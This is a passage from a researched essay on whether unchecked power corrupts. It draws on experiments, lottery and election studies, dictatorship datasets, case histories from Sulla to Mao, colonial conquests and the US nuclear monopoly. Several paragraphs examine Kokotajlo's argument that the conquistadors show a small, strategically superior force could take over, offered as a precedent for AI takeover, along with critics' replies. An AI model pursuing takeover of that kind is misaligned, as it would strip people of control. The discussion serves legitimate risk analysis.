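Foulk's *Being the boss* reports a more realistic experiment, in which 108 managers took part from their own workplaces for ten working days. On half of those days, they did an exercise meant to make them feel powerful. They treated colleagues worse on those days, and also felt that colleagues treated them worse. The study compared each manager's behaviour across days, so lasting differences in character between managers can't explain the result. But the managers reported on their own behaviour, and the exercise changed only how powerful they felt.

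### Whether rich people behave worse

Paul Piff, Keltner and three colleagues published seven studies in 2012 on whether people of higher social class behave less ethically. At a crossroads in California, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of others. In the laboratory, students who thought of themselves as higher in rank took more sweets from a jar meant for children. Piff reported in 2013 that people of higher class also felt more entitled and were more narcissistic.

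The German psychologists Martin Korndörfer, Stefan Schmukle and Boris Egloff expected to confirm this kind of result with larger samples, but they mostly found the opposite. Their eight studies, published in 2015, used representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, some with more than 30,000 people. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity, and gave a larger share of their income. They were also more likely to volunteer and to help strangers. In a game for money with 1,421 players, they were more trusting and more trustworthy.

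The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because someone can give to charity and still drive rudely. People may also exaggerate their generosity in surveys. In an experiment published in 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided that problem by delivering letters to the wrong homes in the Netherlands and counting how many were returned. Rich households returned substantially more than poor ones. The large samples and the letter experiment are both evidence against a general tendency for rich people to behave worse, though they don't rule out worse behaviour in particular situations, such as driving.

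Even if Piff were right, it would be hard to draw conclusions about power. A retired dentist may be rich without being able to order anyone about, and a prison guard on a low wage has great power over prisoners. Class also includes education and upbringing, and most people stay in roughly the class they were born into, so we can't use a difference between classes to predict what would happen to a person who moved up overnight.

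### Lottery winners

The economists David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and Robert Östling, with several colleagues, have studied Swedish lottery winners. They compare players who had the same chance of winning in the same draw, so only luck determines who received more. Swedish government records let them follow the players for many years without relying on the winners' own accounts.

In one of their papers, winners were slightly more likely to be convicted of a crime after their win, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Poor people are more likely than rich people to have criminal convictions, but the data rule out even a fifth of the reduction in crime that this difference would lead us to expect from winning. There was no clear effect on the winners' children either. A sudden fortune therefore doesn't seem to turn many people into criminals, though conviction records wouldn't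 show whether winners became arrogant or neglected their friends.

Men who won the lottery were more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, while women who won were more likely to divorce in the first few years. One explanation is that money made it easier for unhappy wives to leave, which would be a gain in "power to" rather than "power over". In a survey of more than 3,000 players five to 22 years after the draw, winners were more satisfied with their lives, but only by about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000 won.

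Winning money can also change political attitudes. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found in 2014 that British lottery winners became more likely to support the Conservatives and less worried about inequality. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found in 2006 that American winners became more opposed to inheritance taxes, but their views on redistribution in general changed less. People may adopt beliefs that suit their new interests without treating anyone worse in daily life.

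There is also some direct evidence of generosity. Two rich donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, and in 2023 Ryan Dwyer and his colleagues reported that the recipients had voluntarily spent an average of more than $4,700 on other people. Having to tell the researchers how they spent the money may have encouraged them to be generous.

### Politicians who barely won

Public office gives people more control over others than money does. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used the asset declarations that candidates in Indian elections have to make to compare winners and runners-up who stood in the same constituency and then stood again at the next election. The winners' assets grew three to five percentage points faster each year. The pattern also held in very close elections, in which luck largely decided who won.

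Over a five-year term, an extra four percentage points a year would make a winner about a fifth richer than a similar runner-up. Most of the gain went to winners who became ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points a year faster than those of the losers. At those rates, a minister would end the term with between nearly twice and more than three times as much as a similar runner-up. But chief ministers choose their ministers and might be more likely to pick rich and well-connected winners, which could explain some of the difference.

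The close elections are good evidence that office itself makes politicians richer, but they don't prove corruption. A politician may get honest business offers because of his position, and a dishonest one could leave his gains out of his declarations. Both candidates also chose to run, so the findings are about people who seek office. Someone who had never sought it might behave differently.

The effect of office also depends on the setting. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared candidates who narrowly won seats in the British parliament with those who narrowly lost. They found in 2009 that serving roughly doubled Conservatives' wealth at death, but found no detectable gain for Labour members. If office corrupted people regardless of their circumstances, we would expect members of both parties to profit.

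Argentina filled every seat in its lower house at once in 1983, and did the same in its senate in 2001, then drew lots to decide which politicians would serve longer terms. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found in 2011 that those with longer terms generally worked harder, probably because they had more time to benefit from their efforts. This gives some support to Herd's view that security can improve conduct, but even the longest terms lasted only a few years, and politicians who wanted to stay in office needed votes or party support.

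### How small the doses were

The most reliable result is that people who can take more from others, anonymously and at little risk, are more likely to do so. Adding the more profitable option raised the share of selfish leaders by about 20 percentage points in one experiment and 26 in the other, which is a large effect for a few dollars. Even with three followers and four options, 22% of leaders in the first experiment and 53% in the second chose not to gain at others' expense.

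The evidence that power changes character is weaker. The strongest evidence comes from leaders who broke rules they had just endorsed, but bigger temptations might also explain that. Selection can't explain these results, since the leaders were chosen at random, but it may still matter outside the laboratory, where ambitious people can compete for power.

These leaders controlled one to three strangers, usually for less than an hour, while researchers recorded every choice. The Indian politicians had far more power, but they answered to voters and courts. The lottery winners had no authority. None held anything like secure power over a whole society, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how someone with such power would act.

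The effect of power might even reverse as power increases. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Michel Handgraaf and others, in which people with more power over a partner were more selfish, but less so when the partner was completely powerless. Perhaps they felt responsible for a partner who was completely helpless. A ruler whose subjects couldn't resist him might not feel that responsibility, because it is easier to feel responsible for one stranger in a laboratory than for millions of people one never meets.

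## Rulers who gained nearly unchecked power

Rulers have held far more power than the leaders in those experiments, but they weren't assigned it at random, and we mostly remember the ones who did something dramatic. A list of famous tyrants is therefore weak evidence of how such rulers usually behave. If a thousand people had ruled with hardly any restraint and 5% of them were monsters, the list could include fifty tyrants and still omit the other 950 rulers. To find out how often such rulers behave badly, a researcher has to choose them beforehand by how much power they had, not by what they did with it.

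Even a list of every dictator in office today would give a skewed picture of who becomes a dictator. In authoritarian states, reformist leaders tend either to bring in democracy or to lose power fairly quickly, according to Treisman's *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2014). Suppose equal numbers of reformers and hardliners take power, but reformers last four years on average and hardliners last twelve. On a typical day, three-quarters of the dictators in office will be hardliners. Long-serving dictators could therefore look worse than new ones even if power changed none of them.

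### How dictators lose power

Political scientists have compiled lists of leaders and regimes that don't depend on fame. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes a dataset of the people who held power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. It covers how each leader gained and lost power, and what happened to them in the year after they lost it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Its "personalist" dictators, who control policy and appointments themselves, are the closest modern cases to unchecked rulers. In the other regimes, a party, an army or a royal family can restrain the leader.

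Both datasets offer evidence on whether dictators cling to power, and why, though neither measures cruelty. It is hard to find out how many leave voluntarily, because Archigos groups retirement with term limits and election defeats as "regular" exits. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, count 131 voluntary retirements among 1,184 exits between 1945 and 2000, or 11%, but their figure includes democratic leaders. For autocracies alone, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites an estimate by Frantz and Stein that coups account for roughly a third of exits, more than any other type, including regular transitions. If so, at most about a third of autocrats leave voluntarily, and probably far fewer.

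A more precise figure would require agreement on what counts as leaving. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) lists Deng Xiaoping as retiring voluntarily in 1987, while Jones and Olken treat him as China's leader until his death in 1997. The study also counts Reynaldo Bignone, Argentina's last military ruler, as a voluntary retirement, although he called elections after public demonstrations in which a protester died.

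Dictators often have good reason to fear losing power. In the Archigos dataset, 93% of leaders who left by regular means escaped punishment in the following year, compared with 19% of those whom domestic opponents forced out. Of the eight Haitian presidents who lost power between December 1908 and July 1915, four went into exile, one went to prison and three died violently. Geddes and colleagues find that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. They think this helps explain why personalist dictators seldom negotiate their departure. A ruler may therefore refuse to leave out of fear rather than love of power.

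These dictators were also much less secure than they looked. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s fell to military coups. In the decade to 2012, coups accounted for less than 10% of such exits, but popular revolts had become more common. Nobody in these datasets had the fully secure power that Herd has in mind.

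### What happens when a ruler dies by chance

Bad times often cause rulers to lose power, so comparing a country's fortunes before and after a ruler leaves can't alone show how much the ruler mattered. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, such as an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving. They excluded assassinations, since economic trouble might provoke them. That left 77 deaths, 57 of which had enough economic data to use.

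For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth varies a lot anyway, so they tested whether it changed more than usual for that country, in either direction. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, and each period lasts *T* years, chance alone gives the change in average growth a variance of 2σ²/*T*. Jones and Olken divided the square of each observed change by this variance and averaged the results to get a number called *J*. If leaders make no difference, *J* should be about 1. If they do, it should be larger. The effect on yearly growth of having a leader one standard deviation better than average is then

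θ = σ√((*J* − 1)/*T*),

assuming that successive leaders are no more alike than any other two.

For all 57 deaths, *J* was 1.31. With σ at 6 percentage points and *T* at 5, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and θ was 2.1. At that value, if two countries started equally rich, and one had an autocrat a standard deviation better than average and the other had one a standard deviation worse, the first would be more than twice as rich after twenty years. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.00, so their deaths had no detectable effect on growth.

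The difference between autocrats and democrats is less certain than it looks from those numbers. By a rough calculation, if leaders mattered equally in both kinds of country, a gap in *J* at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in eight. But among autocrats, the effect was also strongest for those with the fewest restraints. It was very clear for the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the 15 who ruled with them. Nine deaths is a very small sample, though Jones and Olken saw a similar difference between autocrats with and without legislatures.

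Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer found the same pattern among European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. They used inbreeding in royal families as a nearly random influence on each monarch's ability. More capable monarchs ruled more successful states, but only where no parliament could restrain them. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that individuals matter more when they are unchecked.

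Checks may not be the whole explanation. If elections tend to choose similar people, replacing one leader with another won't change much, even if either had the power to do great good or harm. Voters can also remove bad leaders before they die. Jones and Olken acknowledge that restraints on leaders, methods of choosing them and ways of removing them tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate.

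The study also can't show that power changed anyone, because its model assumes that each leader's quality stays fixed. Jones and Olken did test one implication of Acton's claim. If power corrupts people over time, growth should improve most when a long-serving leader dies. They found that neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted the change in growth, even among autocrats. This is hard to reconcile with Papaioannou and van Zanden's estimate, which implies that growth should rise by a couple of percentage points after the death of a ruler who has served for twenty years. Perhaps the sample of deaths was too small to detect the effect, or the decline under long-serving rulers had other causes. Growth is also a poor measure of corruption, because a ruler can become crueller while the economy does well.

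Growth did not reliably improve when autocrats died either. Jones and Olken's 2003 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* reported a substantial improvement, but in the 2005 version it had shrunk to 0.4 percentage points, which they couldn't distinguish from the small fall after democrats' deaths. This doesn't show that autocracy is harmless, because one autocrat usually replaces another, so most of these deaths let us compare autocrats only with each other and not with democratic leaders. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases.

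*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. A summary of their related work in NYU DRI's *Our Research* describes average growth under a leader as "mostly uninformative" about what that leader contributed. The difference between China's growth under Mao (1.7% a year) and afterwards (5.9% a year) is therefore weak evidence about Mao himself. To judge him, we have to look at what he decided and what he knew at the time.

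### Six rulers

We chose three rulers who gave up power and three who did not, so these cases can't show how common either outcome is. But all six lives are well documented, and we can ask the same questions about each.

| Ruler | How quickly power came | Earlier career | What others could still refuse | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulla | Less than two years of civil war, ending in 82 BC | General who had already marched on Rome once | Very little | Resigned within three years |
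| Diocletian | Less than a year, 284–285 | Guards officer of humble birth | Co-emperors he appointed had their own armies | Abdicated in 305 |
| George Washington | Given command of the army in 1775; president in 1789 | Planter, colonel and legislator | Congress and the states could withhold money and men | Resigned his command in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 |
| Napoleon | A two-day coup in 1799; emperor in 1804 | General | Less each year, until his marshals refused to fight on | Forced out in 1814 and again in 1815 |
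| Stalin | About seven years, 1922–1929 | Revolutionary and party organiser | Colleagues could object until the 1930s | Died in office in 1953 |
| Mao | About 14 years, 1935–1949 | Guerrilla leader | Colleagues could object, at growing risk | Died in office in 1976 |

Stalin and Mao caused by far the most deaths, but they gained power too slowly to be clear cases of a rapid gain. They are evidence against the idea that a slow rise makes power safe, but we can learn little from them about the effect of speed itself.

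After winning the civil war in 82 BC, Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. One ancient writer put the number of victims at 4,700. The biographer Plutarch, writing nearly two centuries later, said that Sulla had been cheerful in his youth and easily moved to pity. He wondered whether power had changed Sulla's nature or only revealed existing wickedness, but left the question for another book. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because Sulla had led an army against Rome six years earlier and had since sacked Athens. He also had far more enemies at his mercy after the civil war, so he could have killed more people without his nature having changed.

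Sulla's resignation is hard to explain if power always makes people want more of it. However, he had killed most of the people likely to take revenge, and tens of thousands of his veterans had settled around Italy. He could expect a safe retirement, unlike most of the personalist dictators whom Geddes and colleagues studied.

Diocletian's rise was even faster. Soldiers proclaimed him emperor in November 284, and within a year his last rival was dead. He shared power with a co-emperor and later two junior ones, probably because one man couldn't defend every frontier. He began his great persecution of Christians in 303, after more than 18 years in power. This may not mean that power had gradually made him worse, because he had already removed Christians from the army, and the Christian writer Lactantius blamed much of the persecution on his junior colleague Galerius. Lactantius also claimed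 that Galerius had bullied Diocletian into abdicating. Lactantius hated both men, so he isn't a reliable witness, but Diocletian had been seriously ill the year before. Three years after abdicating, Diocletian turned down a request to return, supposedly saying that he preferred growing vegetables. This suggests that he had not become attached to power, whatever his original reason for leaving. His retirement didn't protect his widow and daughter, whom a later emperor executed.

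Washington never had absolute power, though people often cite him as proof that someone can resist it. Congress struggled to pay his soldiers, and the states could ignore its requests for money. Congress had also chosen him with the danger of military rule in mind. He had sat in a colonial legislature for over 15 years and in Congress itself, so its members had some idea of what kind of man he was. His resignation is good evidence that a careful body can sometimes select a trustworthy commander, which is the selection account in reverse.

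George Washington had nearly unchecked power over the people he enslaved. As president, he moved enslaved servants in and out of Pennsylvania to stop them from using a state law that let them claim freedom after six months there. When one of them, Ona Judge, escaped in 1796, he tried for years to get her back. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death. His restraint towards fellow citizens, whose good opinion he cared about, was therefore a poor guide to how he treated people who had little power to refuse him.

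Napoleon was ruthless before he ruled France. In March 1799, eight months before his coup, he ordered the killing of more than 2,000 prisoners at Jaffa. This fits the idea that power reveals character better than the idea that power changes it. He changed more clearly in how much opposition he allowed. He purged one of his legislative chambers in 1802 and abolished it in 1807. In 1811 his former ambassador to Russia, Armand de Caulaincourt, spent hours warning him not to invade, but Napoleon invaded the following year. That might be the hubris that Owen describes, but a decade of victories could make most generals overconfident, even those who answer to a government.

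In the winter of 1922–23, Lenin dictated notes warning that Stalin had gathered immense authority and might not use it carefully. He added that Stalin was too rude for his post and that the party should find a way to remove him. A test of disclosure requires this kind of prediction, made by someone who knew Stalin before he had supreme power. The party kept him anyway, partly because his rivals feared each other more, so the case also supports selection. Historians still disagree about how much power changed him. Robert Tucker looked for the roots of his later conduct in his youth, while Stephen Kotkin thinks that building and running the dictatorship did much to make him who he became. In 1937 and 1938, when almost nobody could still oppose him, the secret police recorded about 680,000 executions. The timing fits all three accounts, since by then he had more freedom to kill, had held power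 longer and feared a coming war.

Mao also had a violent record before he ruled China. In the early 1930s he helped lead a purge in which Communists killed thousands of their own soldiers and party members. His willingness to do this did not keep him from winning the contests for leadership.

In four of the six cases, serious violence came before supreme power. This is better evidence that violent people are more likely to gain power, or that power reveals existing character, than that power turns gentle people into killers. But these men already commanded armies or armed followers when the violence began, so smaller amounts of power might have changed them earlier. We can't know how they would have behaved in ordinary jobs.

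### Cruelty and bad information

The Ryazan affair began when the regional party chief, Alexei Larionov, promised to raise meat deliveries from about 50,000 tonnes in 1958 to 150,000 in 1959. Khrushchev insisted that *Pravda* publish the pledge, which made it very hard to withdraw. According to the historians Roy and Zhores Medvedev, Larionov's officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took families' own animals, and bought meat from other regions to deliver as their own. In December 1959 they announced that they had met the target. Larionov received one of the country's highest honours and promised 180,000 tonnes for the next year, but the region delivered only about 30,000. He died in September 1960, apparently by suicide.

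Khrushchev was partly to blame for his own ignorance. He prided himself on knowing about farming, and a cow usually has one calf a year, so he should have known that farmers couldn't triple the supply of beef in twelve months without cheating. He rewarded the official who told him what he wanted to hear, which encouraged others to make similar promises. But once the truth emerged, he didn't punish people for reporting it, and the damage was much smaller than in China.

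The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to rapidly industrialise and collectivise the country, was the deadliest in recorded history. The journalist and historian Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million deaths, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. Several demographers estimate about 30 million, and some estimates are closer to 15 million. The figures differ partly because researchers have to assume a normal death rate in order to subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway. In a population of about 650 million, raising that rate by one per thousand lowers the total by about 2.6 million over four years.

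Mao seems to have been badly misinformed about the 1958 harvest. Local officials competed to report impossible yields, and the government announced a national total of 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was probably about 200 million. Mao wondered aloud what people would do with the surplus. The state took grain from villages according to the false figures. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen later found that provinces tended to hand over more grain when their leaders were close to promotion into the party's top ranks. We would expect this if officials were trying to please Mao, even if none of them wanted a famine.

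By the spring of 1959, Mao knew that some people were starving. He urged officials to slow down and stop exaggerating, though he also accepted claims that peasants were hiding grain. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated it to other leaders, denounced Peng and had him dismissed. The party then purged officials who had expressed similar doubts, and the Leap resumed. China exported more than four million tonnes of grain that year, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. According to official statistics, the death rate peaked in 1960.

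Mao's ignorance can explain much of what went wrong in 1958, but not most of the deaths. He had an honest, well-informed adviser and got rid of him. After that, few people would tell him the truth, so his remaining ignorance was largely his own doing.

It is less clear whether Mao was also malicious. Dikötter quotes him telling officials in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, who studied the record of the meeting, thinks Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. Garnaut's reading seems more plausible, because the discussion was about industrial plans. There is little sign that Mao wanted peasants to starve. But a ruler's indifference can kill as many people as hatred when enough of them depend on him, and Mao cared more about his policy and authority than about finding out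 whether peasants were starving.

These two cases help test Herd's hope that an honest superintelligence would prevent such disasters. It could have told Khrushchev that Larionov's promise was impossible, and told Mao how much grain China actually had in 1958. In 1959 Mao refused to listen to Peng, so a superintelligence would have helped much less then, unless Mao had been more willing to listen to it.

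### What would count against the pessimistic view

Showing that absolute rule doesn't usually end badly would require a list of rulers chosen only for how unchecked they were, and a definition of "badly" fixed in advance. The definition might include famines caused by policy, mass killings of subjects, and ruinous wars that the ruler chose to start. Fewer than half the rulers on the list could easily meet it, in which case absolute rule wouldn't usually end badly. King Mahendra of Nepal and President Léon Mba of Gabon both died in office after ruling with few restraints, and neither is remembered for mass killing. Jones and Olken mention Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as leaders whose successful economic policies a democracy might have blocked.

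Unchecked rulers seem to vary more than checked ones in how well they govern, so the worst of them do far more damage, even if the typical one is mediocre. Suppose each unchecked ruler has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of the Great Leap Forward. Most reigns would pass without one, but a country would have a better than even chance of at least one over 14 such reigns. To refute this claim, a researcher would have to show that catastrophes are no more common under unchecked rulers than under checked ones in countries of similar wealth and size, facing similar wars.

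Hereditary monarchs would be particularly useful for such a test because most of them didn't have to win a contest for power. As with rulers chosen by lot, if those with absolute power behaved much worse than those with strong parliaments, selection couldn't easily explain the difference. The European monarchs in Kokkonen and Sundell's data would be a reasonable place to start. Historians would need to score each reign without knowing which group it belonged to, which would be difficult with someone as famous as Louis XIV.

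## Groups and states that gained a sudden lead over others

Even an absolute monarch lived among his subjects, who paid his taxes and sometimes revolted. When one people suddenly gains a lead over another, the weaker side may have no vote, no court to appeal to and nothing the stronger side needs. The stronger side's members can also restrain each other or goad each other on, so we can't predict what it will do just from how power affects one person.

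The Athenian assembly decided the fate of places whose people had no vote in it. In 427 BC, it voted to kill every man in Mytilene, an allied city that had revolted, and sent a ship with the order. The next day the citizens debated again, narrowly reversed the decision and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time. Eleven years later, Athens killed the men of Melos, a small island that had refused to submit, and enslaved the women and children.

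A group's behaviour also depends on who has to agree before it acts. Suppose each of ten captains has a 10% chance of wanting to attack a peaceful town. If any of them can attack on his own, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If six of them have to agree, the chance is about one in 7,000. This assumes that the captains decide independently. If they share the same customs, or envy the first one to come home rich, a vote will restrain them much less.

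### The Iberian conquests

Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in 1519, although the governor of Cuba had tried to stop him. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* puts his force at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. By August 1521, he and his local allies had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of some 40,000 nearby. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Spaniards collected a huge ransom and then executed him anyway. In Asia, Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, took Goa for Portugal in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

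The conquistadors wanted gold, land and status, and many believed they were also serving God. In Spanish America, they forced native people to work for them under grants called encomiendas. Charles V, the king of Spain, tried to phase out the grants in 1542, partly because friars had reported terrible abuses and partly because he didn't want lords in his colonies to become too powerful. Settlers in Peru rebelled against his viceroy, and in 1545 he again allowed them to leave the grants to their heirs. The king gained less from each abuse than the settlers did, so it was easier for him to listen to the friars.

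Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, has used Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover, to argue that taking over the world doesn't require more power than everyone else combined. In his account, the conquistadors began with a tiny share of the region's resources and only a modest lead in technology, but were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. For example, the Incas had never met anyone like Pizarro, who could learn from Cortés.

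Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases. He thought three such conquerors from one small region within a generation were too many to be luck. Before he had heard of Albuquerque, he had guessed that a third case would exist. The correct guess gives his argument some support, but he was looking for another success, not counting failures. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

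Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Hewitt and Lawson, in a textbook account, credit smallpox with as much of Cortés's victory as his weapons and strategy. Kokotajlo answered that disease hadn't helped the Portuguese in Asia. He also argued that even if it had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size, instead of 10,000 times. One critic thought this badly underestimated the damage, because a society that loses 90% of its people may lose nearly all its ability to organise. But the native population fell by something like 90% over about a century, mostly after the Spaniards had won, so the society Cortés fought had not yet lost that many people. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three histories.

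Local allies are a bigger problem for the analogy. Historians such as Matthew Restall stress that native enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting. A plausible guess is that 900 Spaniards and 75,000 allies besieged Tenochtitlan, which would make only about 1% of the besiegers Spanish. The conquest is then less an example of a tiny force defeating an empire than of one taking over an alliance. This still supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, but it means the conquest depended on the empire having many resentful neighbours.

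Kokotajlo asked whether a small group can win, and he didn't claim that the winners behaved well. The fate of Cortés's allies gives some evidence of how they behaved. Tlaxcala, which supplied many of his soldiers, kept its own government and several privileges under Spanish rule, while the conquerors shared out most other communities as sources of labour and tribute. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, Cortés hanged two of his own men for stealing from Indians. He had also led a massacre of thousands at Cholula in 1519, so he could evidently be strict or murderous depending on what he thought the campaign required.

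### Muskets in New Zealand and the Chatham Islands

In the early nineteenth century, Māori in the far north of New Zealand obtained muskets from Europeans before most other Māori did. Hongi Hika, a leader of the Ngāpuhi tribe, visited England in 1820 and collected several hundred muskets in Sydney on his way home. From 1821, he led expeditions against southern tribes that had few or none. By rough estimates, the fighting between tribes in these decades, known as the Musket Wars, killed 20,000 people out of a population of 100,000.

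Hongi had old defeats to avenge, including a battle in about 1807 in which a rival tribe killed two of his brothers. The historian Angela Ballara argues that Māori fought these wars for customary reasons that predated the musket. She seems right about the motives, but a tribe with muskets could now act on a grievance at much less risk. The wars died down in the 1830s as the other tribes bought muskets too, which we would expect if the lead had encouraged attacks. Exhaustion and the spread of Christianity probably also helped end them.

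In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, seized a European ship and sailed to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. About 1,600 Moriori lived there. They shared Polynesian ancestors with the Māori but had no guns, and they followed an old law against killing. At a council, some younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping the law and offering to share the islands. The invaders killed 200 to 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after decades of disease and harsh treatment, only about 100 Moriori were left.

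The invaders may have thought the council was preparing for war, as a Māori council might well have been. Fear could therefore explain some of the early killing, but not why they kept slaves for more than 25 years. They had left their own homeland under attack from better-armed tribes, and this doesn't seem to have made them gentler. One of them later told a court that they had taken possession of the islands according to their customs. Involving more people in a decision provides little restraint when they all accept the same custom.

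### The atomic bombings and the Baruch Plan

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after first testing the weapon, and another on Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. American aircraft had already burned dozens of Japanese cities, and a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed about 100,000 people. Because the atomic bombings continued this existing campaign against cities, they are poor evidence that gaining a new power changed how the United States behaved.

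In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) argues that President Truman received misleading information about the atomic bombing and thought the target was purely military. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Secretary of War Henry Stimson's notes of his briefings never indicate that he told Truman civilians would die, and a sample announcement named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". This isn't conclusive, since the notes may be incomplete. But on 10 August Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Conventional bombing raids continued until Japan surrendered.

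The American Foreign Relations article *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that Truman also expected the bomb to be useful against the Soviet Union, but considers the historian Gar Alperovitz's version of this claim overstated. On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman said on the radio that the bomb was too dangerous to be loose in a "lawless world". American officials spent the next year arguing over whether that danger was a reason to share control of the bomb or to keep sole control.

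*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the American offer changed. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. In March 1946, a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would keep making bombs until the authority existed, and then hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages.

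Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the offer in June, made it much tougher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that would require all countries to destroy their atomic weapons within three months of its taking effect, leave each country to punish its own violators, and keep the Security Council veto.

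Each side's plan required the other to give up its main protection first, which was secrecy for the Soviet Union and the bomb for the United States. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it. By then both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Remarkably, influential people in the only country with the atomic bomb seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Oppenheimer's group sincerely believed in its plan. But the plan became less generous when it passed to Baruch, and the United States put his version to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is in some ways a single observation, since one large shock could have changed how it ended.

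### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to wage a preventive war, so that no other country could get the bomb. The political scientist George Quester lists Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard and the generals Leslie Groves, Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad among the advocates, in a book that Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*. Few of the people Quester lists called for such a war in public. The real number of supporters may have been higher because, as the historian Gian Gentile points out, leaders were often cryptic about an idea that violated the American ideal of never striking first.

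The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a man of the left, was the most surprising advocate. He wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, and if necessary fight one, so that a world government could prevent a far worse war later. On this reasoning, a preventive war that costs *C* lives is worth fighting if

*C* < Δ*p* × *L*,

where *L* is the number of deaths in the later war and Δ*p* is how much the preventive war reduces the chance of it. If the figures were 10 million and 200 million, reducing the chance by more than five percentage points would be enough. Nobody could estimate Δ*p* to within five points. Quester thought that a preventive war would have been only a temporary solution, which would make Δ*p* smaller. A kind person with too much confidence in his own estimate could therefore have started a war that killed ten million people for nothing.

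The US nuclear arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the lower figures in the table, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones. The figures may differ because the sources define a finished weapon differently.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
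|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation. In September 1945, Norstad estimated that the United States would need at least 123 bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. When a civilian commission took charge of the arsenal at the start of 1947, the United States probably had parts for only seven, and none was fully assembled. On either set of figures, it reached 123 only in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August of that year.

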